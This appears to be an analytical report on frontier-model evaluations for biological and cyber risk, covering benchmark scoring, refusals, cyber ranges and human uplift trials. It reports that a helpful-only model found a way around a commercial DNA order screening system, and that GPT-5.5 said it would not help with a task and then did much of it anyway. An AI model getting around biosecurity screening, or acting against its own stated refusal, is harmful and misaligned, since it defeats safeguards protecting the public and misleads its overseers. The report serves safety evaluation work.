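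chance of credit = q^m

If each question has six statements, a test-taker who judges about 78% of statements correctly would get credit for 23% of the questions, and one who judges about 90% correctly would get credit for 53%. Those scores are close to the virologists' average and GPT-5.5's result, respectively, so a 30-point gap between them could come from a difference of only about 12 points in accuracy on single statements. This estimate is rough because it assumes that judgements are independent, whereas a person who misunderstands the situation will get several statements wrong at once.

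Mistakes in the answer key also distort scores more under the new format. If the key is wrong about one statement in 20, a test-taker who judged every statement correctly would be marked right on only 74% (0.95^6) of six-statement questions. A model that scores 54% might then be much closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

The change in scoring gave models more room to improve without requiring new questions. But it also lowered the experts' scores, so the test was no better at showing that a model lacked an expert's knowledge. When OpenAI published its first results on the new form in August 2025, every model it tested scored above the experts' 22.1%.

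### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test knowledge that people gain from doing experiments themselves. The test, introduced alongside GPT-5, uses procedures that are not available online. It complements open-ended ProtocolQA, whose questions come from well-known published procedures.

Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out procedures they had used themselves, listing every step, piece of equipment and reagent. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to significantly change several steps. They wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question introduces a subtle or realistic mistake, such as failing to break up a sample properly, and describes the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong and give a short written answer.

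After independent experts reviewed the questions, the set contained 52 procedures and 156 questions. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other experts with PhDs. It calls the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, an indicative threshold for the High level.

With only 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so one or two different recruits could have moved the cutoff noticeably. If these experts' scores varied as much as the virologists' scores on VCT seem to have, the cutoff would have a margin of error of about ±9 points. The model's score of 36.4% on 156 questions also has a margin of about ±8 points, perhaps more because several questions share each procedure, as in BioLP-Bench.

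GPT-5 scored highest when OpenAI introduced the test, but it was only one percentage point ahead of o3, a difference of one or two questions. This lead is not evidence that GPT-5 was better at troubleshooting. SecureBio also found the two models about equally capable across its own tests.

By August 2026, models had passed the cutoff on TroubleshootingBench too. OpenAI reported that updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna both scored above it, and above the cutoffs for VCT and OpenAI's older tacit-knowledge questions. The only cutoff they missed was on open-ended ProtocolQA, where Sol scored 44% against a cutoff of 54%. Models passed the cutoff on the newer, private TroubleshootingBench before the one on the older, public ProtocolQA, perhaps partly because the ProtocolQA cutoff is much higher.

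### SecureBio's other knowledge tests

SecureBio modelled two further tests on VCT, both text-only. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work on a few human pathogens that experts identified as especially worrying if misused.

World-Class Biology, the fourth of SecureBio's knowledge tests, has 96 questions on advanced subjects that only a handful of specialists worldwide know well. Models write their own answers, and a grader checks each one against a list of required and prohibited points.

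The table shows scores for four OpenAI models. SecureBio tested o3 and GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

| Test | Human experts | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | about 22% | 42.0% | 41.4% | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular biology | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Human pathogens | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% | 64.7% | – |
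| World-Class Biology | – | 44.1% | 47.6% | 53.2% | about 68% |

Models outperform experts most on the pathogen test, although its subject is more specialised and more dangerous than general molecular biology. Much of the relevant knowledge may be in published papers, which models were trained on and few people could keep up with. If so, the test depends less on hands-on experience than SecureBio intended.

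World-Class Biology is the only one of the four tests with a large recent jump in scores. SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. A few months earlier, SecureBio had reported 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, and it may have since retested the finished model or changed its method. Sol clearly improved on GPT-5.5, by about 9 points or about 15 depending on which score is used.

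SecureBio reports very small error margins for some of these scores, such as ±0.6 points for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology, but like OpenAI's margins, they cover only the variation between repeated attempts. The test has only 96 questions, so a different but equally good set could easily have moved the score by 10 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four tests, so the tests can now only compare the newest models by how far they exceed the experts.

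### Tasks for agents

Answering questions about biology is different from doing the computer work that now accompanies it, so SecureBio built tests in which a model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. ABC-Bench has three tasks. In the first, the agent designs DNA fragments that would join into a longer target sequence. In the second, it must get a design past the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. In the third, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

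Models saturated one of these tasks, fragment design, almost immediately. In SecureBio's 2025 tests, a helpful-only version of o3 got a perfect score and the equivalent version of GPT-5 scored 97.5%. Their scores fell to 49% and 58%, respectively, when the design also had to pass the manufacturers' checks.

The robot task was much harder. Helpful-only GPT-5 scored 15%, and o3 scored 22%, which matched the human baseline. However, Chan and colleagues report that every model in the ABC-Bench study beat the median expert on all three tasks. The two accounts may use different baselines or different versions of the tasks. Chan and colleagues also report that in three laboratory experiments, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini directed a robot that assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Few results in this field have been tested in a laboratory like this, though a robot assembling DNA is only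 a small part of any biological project.

A second set of tasks, called ABLE, follows the stages of designing a protein with specialised biological AI tools, from planning to checking the finished design. Mueller and Donoughe found that agents in 2025 could use the tools well but applied knowledge inconsistently across several steps. In 2026, SecureBio added ReproBAIT, in which an agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild the tool. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance.

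### How refusals change a score

Refusals lower a score by an amount that a tester can only put limits on. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right. If it had answered everything, its score would have been somewhere between these limits:

lowest possible score = a × (1 − r)

highest possible score = a × (1 − r) + r

The two limits always differ by r, the share of questions refused. If a model refuses 5% of the questions, its score is fairly well defined. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's pathogen test, so its score is almost useless for estimating how it would have done if it had answered them all.

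SecureBio usually corrects for refusals by reporting a, the accuracy on the questions the model answered. This assumes that the refused questions were about as hard for the model as the others. That is doubtful, because a model is most likely to refuse the questions that seem most dangerous, and those could be unusually hard or easy.

The correction can decide which model scores higher. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions on World-Class Biology and scored 63.2% after correction. Had it answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 53% to 69%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% with very few refusals, so it might have been almost equal to GPT-5.2 Pro or far behind it.

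The two scores that OpenAI reports for its tacit-knowledge questions correspond to the two limits. In August 2026, OpenAI used the upper limit, 82.97%, when it judged that GPT-5.6 Luna had passed the 80% cutoff. This is the cautious choice, since a refusal can't make the model look less capable. But the set has only 60 questions, so a few refusals are enough to raise a model's score above the cutoff.

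For agent tasks, testing a helpful-only model is often a simpler solution. The launch version of GPT-5 refused all of SecureBio's agent and long-form prompts, so testers could learn about its abilities only from the helpful-only version. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol also refused outright to try getting past DNA manufacturers' checks, while the helpful-only version set a new record on that task. SecureBio said this version reliably found a known way around one commercial screening system, though the method would be inconvenient to use in practice.

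On the knowledge tests, however, helpful-only versions sometimes did worse than the normal ones. GPT-5 scored 53.7% on the pathogen test, and its helpful-only version scored 42.9%. For o3, the scores were 58.3% and 46.0%. The normal versions rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could not raise scores much. The extra training needed to remove refusals may have harmed the models' other abilities, or OpenAI may have made the helpful-only versions from less finished models. A developer that tested only the helpful-only version would have underestimated both models by more than ten points, so testing both versions and using the higher score is safer.

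Models sometimes refuse a task and then do some or all of it anyway. On one ABLE task, GPT-5.5 said in every run that it would not help, but it often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. In other cases it refused and kept using the tools until it had finished part or all of the work. Counting these runs as failures would underestimate the model's capabilities. SecureBio's corrected score leaves them out, which discards evidence that the refusal did not work. Evaluators can find these cases only by reading what the model did after it refused.

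### Tests of biological design

Because models have passed most of the cutoffs for helping a novice, OpenAI has added tests for the Critical level, which covers highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI assumes that designing a new pathogen would be an important obstacle and uses harmless design problems as proxies. It bases the cutoffs on judgements about what success rate would make a practical difference, not on experts' scores on the same problems.

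In one test, the model receives five very similar proteins that other software has rated as likely to attach to a target, and has to identify the only one that did so in laboratory experiments. In another, the model designs DNA sequences that certain proteins should attach to strongly, and competes against a freely available design program on 550 tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported scores far below the cutoffs on both tests. With four attempts per problem, GPT-5.5 solved 0.4% of the protein problems, where the cutoff was 50%, and it beat the design program on 13.8% of the DNA tasks, where the cutoff was 80%. Four months later OpenAI lowered the protein cutoff to 30% and raised the DNA cutoff to 90%, based on a survey of 20 outside experts and its own specialists' judgement. GPT-5.5's scores are also below the new cutoffs, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's were too.

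The 0.4% score is far below chance. A model that picked one of the five proteins at random would be right 20% of the time, and right at least once in four attempts on 59% of the problems. OpenAI doesn't tell the model how many of the five attach to the target, so GPT-5.5 may usually have chosen several or none. If so, a user could raise its score a lot by telling it to pick exactly one, without making it any better at biology. A score below chance is therefore weak evidence that a model is far from the cutoff.

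In a third test, the model predicts how well different versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package their contents. The July version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 against a cutoff of 0.600, much closer than on the other two tests. OpenAI did not run this test on the August version. It required scores above the cutoff on a majority of the three tests, and the August version had already scored below the cutoff on the other two.

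OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor on general biochemistry problems. It had decided beforehand that a rise of 30 percentage points would call for further investigation. The rise was 1.35 points for GPT-5.5 and 8.29 for GPT-5.5 Pro. A threshold for the gain from one model to the next can detect a sudden jump but miss steady progress. Five successive models could each gain 8 points, for a total of 40, without triggering an investigation.

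## Harder hacking tests and simulated networks

By February 2025, OpenAI had concluded that capture-the-flag challenges, each a single well-defined task, were a poor guide to whether a model could carry out a real cyberattack. It planned to add more challenges, write small new ones that each imitate a known attacker behaviour, and build a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must complete a whole attack. OpenAI introduced the range in April 2025 and a rebuilt set of challenges in July. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had saturated the rebuilt challenges and passed 14 of the 15 scenarios then in the range.

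### The rebuilt challenge set

For its July 2025 evaluation of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI removed challenges that were trivial or tested no meaningful skill, added more recent ones, and balanced the types of challenge across difficulty levels. Models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set. OpenAI did not say whether this meant percentage points or a proportion of the old score, but o4-mini could not have lost 50 points because it had solved only 41% of the old professional challenges. If the figure is a proportion, o3's professional score would have fallen from 59% to between 30% and 41%.

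Comparing o3's April score with ChatGPT agent's July score would therefore have made the newer model look much worse at hacking. OpenAI avoided this by rerunning o3 and o4-mini on the new set. The three models scored about the same, with ChatGPT agent slightly ahead on collegiate challenges and slightly behind on the others.

In December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) dropped the high-school and collegiate levels and reported only professional results for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model. The model set a new record at that level, partly because of compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Earlier models tended to lose track of their work at that point, so some of their failures on long challenges were due more to limited memory than to limited hacking skill.

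GPT-5.5 saturated the professional challenges in April 2026, and OpenAI didn't run them on the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro. The rebuilt set had lasted nine months. Some of the rise in scores may be due to contamination, since the challenges are public and people publish solutions after a contest. A challenge that was too recent to be in a model's training data in July 2025 may well have been in that of a model released the following spring.

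Live competitions avoid this problem because nobody has published solutions yet. Palisade Research entered GPT-5 in live events in 2025, and in one of them it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. The rank is probably more informative than the percentage, because many entrants in open competitions solve only a challenge or two. The result also provides a comparison with humans, which OpenAI's own challenges lack. In August 2025, OpenAI found GPT-5 no better than earlier models at capture-the-flag challenges, but that finding is less reassuring given how few people beat GPT-5 in the live event. Live events can't be repeated under the same conditions, though, so it is hard to use them to compare models.

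### Grading challenges by human time

Cybench, a set of 40 professional competition tasks that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, rates each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The hardest took almost 25 hours. The models tested, including o1-preview, solved only tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less.

Those 11 minutes are more informative than a percentage. A score of 20% depends on how many easy tasks the set includes, whereas a time limit means roughly the same thing on any set. The time limit also shows how much room is left for improvement. A test whose hardest task takes people an hour will probably saturate well before one whose hardest task takes them a day.

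First-solve times are still a rough measure of difficulty. They record the fastest of many teams, and several people may have worked on the task together, so an ordinary professional working alone would usually need longer. A strong team may also have started with a different task, which would make an easy one look hard. People and models can also find different things difficult. For example, searching thousands of lines of code may take a person an afternoon and a model a few minutes.

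### CVE-Bench and consistency

In its December 2025 card, OpenAI said it had chosen its three main hacking tests by studying past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It found that each incident had required three skills: finding advanced flaws that are useful in a real operation, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It used the professional challenges to test the first skill, the cyber range for the second and CVE-Bench for the third. Excelling on all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for OpenAI to consider a model High, so a weak result on any one could support the argument that a model was below High.

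CVE-Bench, which Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues published in 2025, is a public set of 40 challenges based on real flaws in web applications. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public register of software flaws.) OpenAI could get only 34 of them to run on its systems. The model receives a general description of its goal but not of the flaw, and it can't see the source code, so it has to investigate the running application from outside.

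The benchmark's name for this version of the task, "zero-day", could mislead readers. The prompt doesn't describe the flaw, but the flaw is on a public register, so a model may have read about it in training. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than the name implies that the model can find unknown flaws.

OpenAI scored CVE-Bench by the success rate on single attempts, averaged over three tries, instead of counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked (pass@12). Its security specialists considered the flaws in the benchmark fairly straightforward, and the test was meant to show whether a model could exploit them reliably. Reliability matters to an attacker because each failed attempt costs money and may alert the target. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would score almost 100% under pass@12, but it has only about an 11% chance of succeeding against ten targets in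 a row.

GPT-5.2-Codex did well, but OpenAI judged that a consistent pattern of even occasional mistakes was incompatible with large-scale attacks. Among later models, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking but lower than GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than the models before it. With 34 challenges, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so CVE-Bench cannot reliably rank models with scores this close.

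OpenAI also acknowledged that CVE-Bench covers only web applications. Flaws in operating systems are usually more valuable to an attacker, and a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could find them.

### Irregular's graded challenges

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tests OpenAI's models with private challenges in three categories. These are network attack simulation (exploring a network and moving through it), vulnerability research (finding and exploiting software flaws), and evasion (avoiding detection). Pattern Labs calls them atomic challenges because each one tests a narrow skill. Google DeepMind also moved on from InterCode-CTF to challenges that each test a key skill.

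In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, according to OpenAI. Pattern Labs concluded from the failures on hard challenges that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. But GPT-5 did solve one challenge that o3 had failed, in which it had to obtain a file from a computer on a small network without being told how the machines communicated. It first tried to attack the computer directly. When that failed, it explored the rest of the network, worked out from activity logs how the machines exchanged files, and found an indirect route.

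In August 2025 the hard challenges were still unsolved, which supported an inability argument. That result lasted until December, when GPT-5.2 was released and solved four of the five hard challenges that Irregular was then using. GPT-5.4 solved all five in March 2026, and a month later GPT-5.5 solved every atomic challenge, including the medium ones.

Some of that change came from better elicitation. GPT-5 had 50 turns per challenge, while Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 up to 1,000 turns and turned on compaction. GPT-5 might have solved some of the hard challenges under the same conditions, in which case the August result understated how close it was to being dangerous.

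Irregular also has a harder test, CyScenarioBench, in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage operation, follow constraints, and recover when something goes wrong. The table gives average success rates over repeated attempts. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

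| Model | Network attack simulation | Vulnerability research | Evasion | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 35% | 51% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 73% | 48% | 9% to 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Irregular changed the number of turns and the mix of challenges. For example, leaving out the easy challenges for GPT-5.2-Codex probably made its improvement over GPT-5 look smaller, although the extra turns helped it.

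Evasion scores have hardly moved in a year, while scores in the other two categories have reached the maximum. Impossible challenges can't fully explain the lack of progress, since GPT-5.5 solved every evasion challenge at least once. Models can apparently avoid detection, but not reliably. Irregular's overall assessment was similar. It thought GPT-5.5 could significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers, but that weak operational security (the habits that keep an attacker hidden) would limit the model in practice.

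GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench in December 2025. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 in April, and Astra solved 9 of the 10 that Irregular used in September. The test was nearly saturated after nine months, measured by the share of scenarios solved at least once. Astra's average success rate was 59%, so the test can still measure some improvement in reliability.

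Irregular also reports the cost per success, which is the total cost of running the model divided by the number of successful attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex cost $5.90 per success in vulnerability research and $32.80 in network attack simulation. Cost can still distinguish models after all of them have solved a challenge. It also matters because a criminal can try an attack against thousands of targets if it costs only a few dollars. On CyScenarioBench, the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The success rate rose by a factor of almost three, so each attempt cost about the same and the saving came from failing less often.

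### OpenAI's cyber range

OpenAI opened its range in April 2025 with two scenarios. In the first, the model starts with access to one machine on a small online shop's network and has to obtain sensitive data from the shop's cloud storage. Attackers already know all the steps involved, but the model doesn't know where the weaknesses are or in what order to use them. The second scenario, which OpenAI considered closer to a capture-the-flag challenge, has only two machines. It tested whether a model could manage even a short sequence of steps.

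OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help. At the first level, the model received only the goal and a way into the network. At the second, it also received a rough plan, and at the third, it received part of the code needed for the attack. No model solved either scenario at the first two levels. At the third, o3 and o4-mini solved both, and the older o1 and o3-mini solved the smaller one.

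Comparing these conditions shows where a model gets stuck. Without help, models in the online shop test found the relevant machines but rarely got further. With the plan, which named the important components and their rough order, o3 and o4-mini usually obtained an administrator's password. They then failed to take control of the web server, and got past that point only with the supplied code.

OpenAI tracked this progress by searching the records for signs of milestones, such as the password appearing in the text. This method gives partial credit where a pass-or-fail score would be zero, but it can mislead. In July, ChatGPT agent found the web server's user name more often than other models did, but OpenAI suspected that it had guessed the name.

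For GPT-5 in August, OpenAI expanded the range to five scenarios and dropped the condition with supplied code, which had become too easy. GPT-5 solved none of the five unaided. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did better, solving the two-machine scenario twice in 30 attempts, probably because it worked for longer before giving up. With hints, it was also the first model to solve the online shop. By December, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved the shop without hints, so OpenAI had a few months' warning from the hinted result.

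ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at the two-machine scenario in July, then solved it once in 30 attempts in August. This could have happened without any change to the model. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row. A developer that stopped after the first 16 attempts would have reported that the model could not do the task.

OpenAI then simplified the scoring. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

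| Model | Card published | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | December 2025 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 8 of 11 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, larger range | March 2026 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14 of 15 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's pass rate dropped from 73% to 53% because OpenAI had added four scenarios and the model failed them all. The additions left more room for scores on the range to rise, but GPT-5.5 had closed most of that gap by the following month.

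Scoring each scenario as pass or fail also makes the results noisy. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing. This may be why GPT-5.2-Codex passed the Leaked Token scenario, the next two models failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it again. GPT-5.2-Codex also solved it in a way the designers had not intended. A gap of one scenario, such as the one between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, is therefore not evidence of a difference in ability.

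In March 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons why success in the range would not prove that a model could attack a well-defended organisation. The networks lack defenders who might notice the intrusion and stop it, and they contain less clutter than networks people have used for years, so the right path is easier to spot. One newer scenario, however, temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many alarms. GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass it, and OpenAI attributed the model's higher pass rate to persistence.

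### A range of 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a range with a much longer attack. The model has to complete 32 steps on a simulated company network, a task the institute estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That was still the highest success rate when the institute tested GPT-5.5, which finished in 1 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never finished.

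Long attacks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a model completes each step with probability p, and a failure at any step ends the attempt, then

chance of finishing = p^32

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 99% | 72% |

The real attack is easier than the calculation implies, because a model can retry many steps. But the calculation helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to frequently solved in a short time. A rise in the success rate per step from 90% to 96% would be hard to detect on a test of single skills, yet it raises the chance of finishing about eightfold. A score of zero on a long range is therefore weak evidence that a model is far from finishing it, so testers should also record how many steps it completes.

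Ten attempts are also too few for precise comparison. The difference between Mythos Preview's three successes and GPT-5.5's one could easily be due to chance. A model that would finish 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so GPT-5.4's failure to finish doesn't rule out some ability.

The institute's shorter tasks left less room to measure further improvement. GPT-5.5 solved all of the lower-difficulty ones and, when given five attempts, scored 90.5% on the expert-level ones, with a margin of error of ±12.9 points. GPT-5.4 had scored 71.4%, with a margin of ±19.8 points. These scores are consistent with GPT-5.5 solving 19 of 21 tasks and GPT-5.4 solving 15. Unlike the margins in OpenAI's cards, these seem to account for the small number of tasks. They overlap, so the improvement is likely but uncertain.

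The estimate of 20 hours makes the range easier to compare with other tests, but human time combines how hard the steps are with how many there are. Cybench's hardest task, which took the fastest human team about 25 hours, is a single puzzle, while the range consists of many steps that exploit common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. A model could be good at long, routine attacks and bad at hard puzzles, or the reverse, even if both take people the same number of hours. The 20-hour figure is also an estimate, not the recorded time of a person who completed the range.

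The institute judged that GPT-5.5's success might mean it could attack small company networks without human help, if the network had weak security and the attacker already had access to it. The institute's test range also has no active defences. Even with these limits, this is a much more specific claim about danger than any capture-the-flag score could support.

### Real software with no planted flaw

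For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used a test called VulnLMP, in which the model looks for unknown flaws in widely used and well-protected programs, including web browsers. The model can pursue many lines of investigation at once over several days. OpenAI treats a crash as only a lead unless the model produces evidence that separate checking software can reproduce.

GPT-5.5 found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control over the program, but it never produced a complete working attack. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. OpenAI used the result as evidence that the model's hacking capability was High but below Critical. This test could therefore still support an argument that the model lacked a dangerous capability, which the professional challenges no longer could.

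Irregular's FrontierCyber applies a similar idea on a larger scale. It has 226 challenges involving current, commercially available software and devices. Each has a goal that Irregular can verify, but no planted flaw and no known route to a solution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and a mobile device, which Irregular is reporting to the organisations responsible. Astra found the browser flaw with an important safety feature switched off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to exploit it.

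| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular did not predict the difficulty of its challenges very accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Cybench grades challenges by how long people took to solve them, but Irregular could do this only for challenges that people had already solved.

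Using current software partly protects the test from contamination, because the answers do not exist until someone finds them. It also means that the test changes, because once a company repairs a flaw that Astra found, the next model will need to find another, which may be harder. Irregular dealt with this by comparing the two models on the same snapshot of the benchmark, but scores from different years will be difficult to compare.

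The zeros on the Elite challenges may not give developers the headroom they need. These challenges have no planted flaw, so some may have no solution that anyone could find in the time allowed. Until a person or a model solves one, a developer can't tell whether a zero reflects the limits of the model, which would presumably put it below the most dangerous level, or the limits of the test.

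## Trials that measure what people achieve with a model's help

Biology tests measure how well a model answers an expert's questions. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and then do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the questions in tests such as VCT use technical terms a beginner may not know. An expert can also recognize and discard a bad suggestion that a beginner would follow. A model can therefore outscore virologists on these tests without being much help to someone with no laboratory experience.

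An uplift trial directly measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment evens out skill and motivation on average, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the model. Ideally the graders don't know which group produced a piece of work, but the participants always know whether they have a model's help.

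The group without a model can still use the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the fair comparison is with the most easily accessible alternative. If both groups do well, the task is easier than people had hoped, and safeguards on the model would do little to reduce the danger. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* also considers this possibility.

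### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of this kind. It took place in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

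Together, the five tasks imitated building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The three core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Two couriers who had no part in the grading collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together, so the assessors could not tell whose it was.

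Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and the model group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but reached it among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions.

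Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task can carry through to the end.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%. By the usual formula, it would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

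Forecasters had also expected more participants to succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Four successes among the 77 participants with models are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, so the trial rules out the 27% forecast, though it was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

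### What the pooled estimate allows and excludes

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that language models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5%.

Suppose 20% of novices can do a task with only the internet. The best estimate is that 28% could do it with a model, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%, so the model could slightly hinder people or more than double their success rate. A tripling or a fivefold gain is very unlikely. A developer could therefore cite this result in a safety case that depends on ruling out a fivefold gain, but not in one that depends on ruling out a doubling.

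The estimate is also less reliable than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. It applies to a single task, and modest gains on each task could in principle multiply over a long project. However, the same analysis estimated a gain of 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks, which gives no sign that the gains multiply.

### Trials on written and computer-based tasks

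Trials of written planning have found much larger gains. In a trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

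The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported the gains as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower cutoff, but close enough that Anthropic did not rule out the danger and applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

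With so few people, the ratio is very uncertain. Anthropic gave the internet group's score as 25% ± 13%. If that is the margin of error on the average, then even ignoring any error in the Opus 4 group's score, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 5.3, a range that includes both cutoffs.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noticed another problem with the upper cutoff. Five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, so if plans could score no more than 100%, no model could have reached the cutoff, however dangerous it was. Anthropic gave an alternative cutoff in terms of "raw uplift", but Ho and Berg could not tell for certain how the two were related.

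Few other developers reported any such trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic with one in its July 2025 table of seven companies. OpenAI had earlier run a trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain that could have been due to chance. Chan and colleagues describe that result and a similar one from the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

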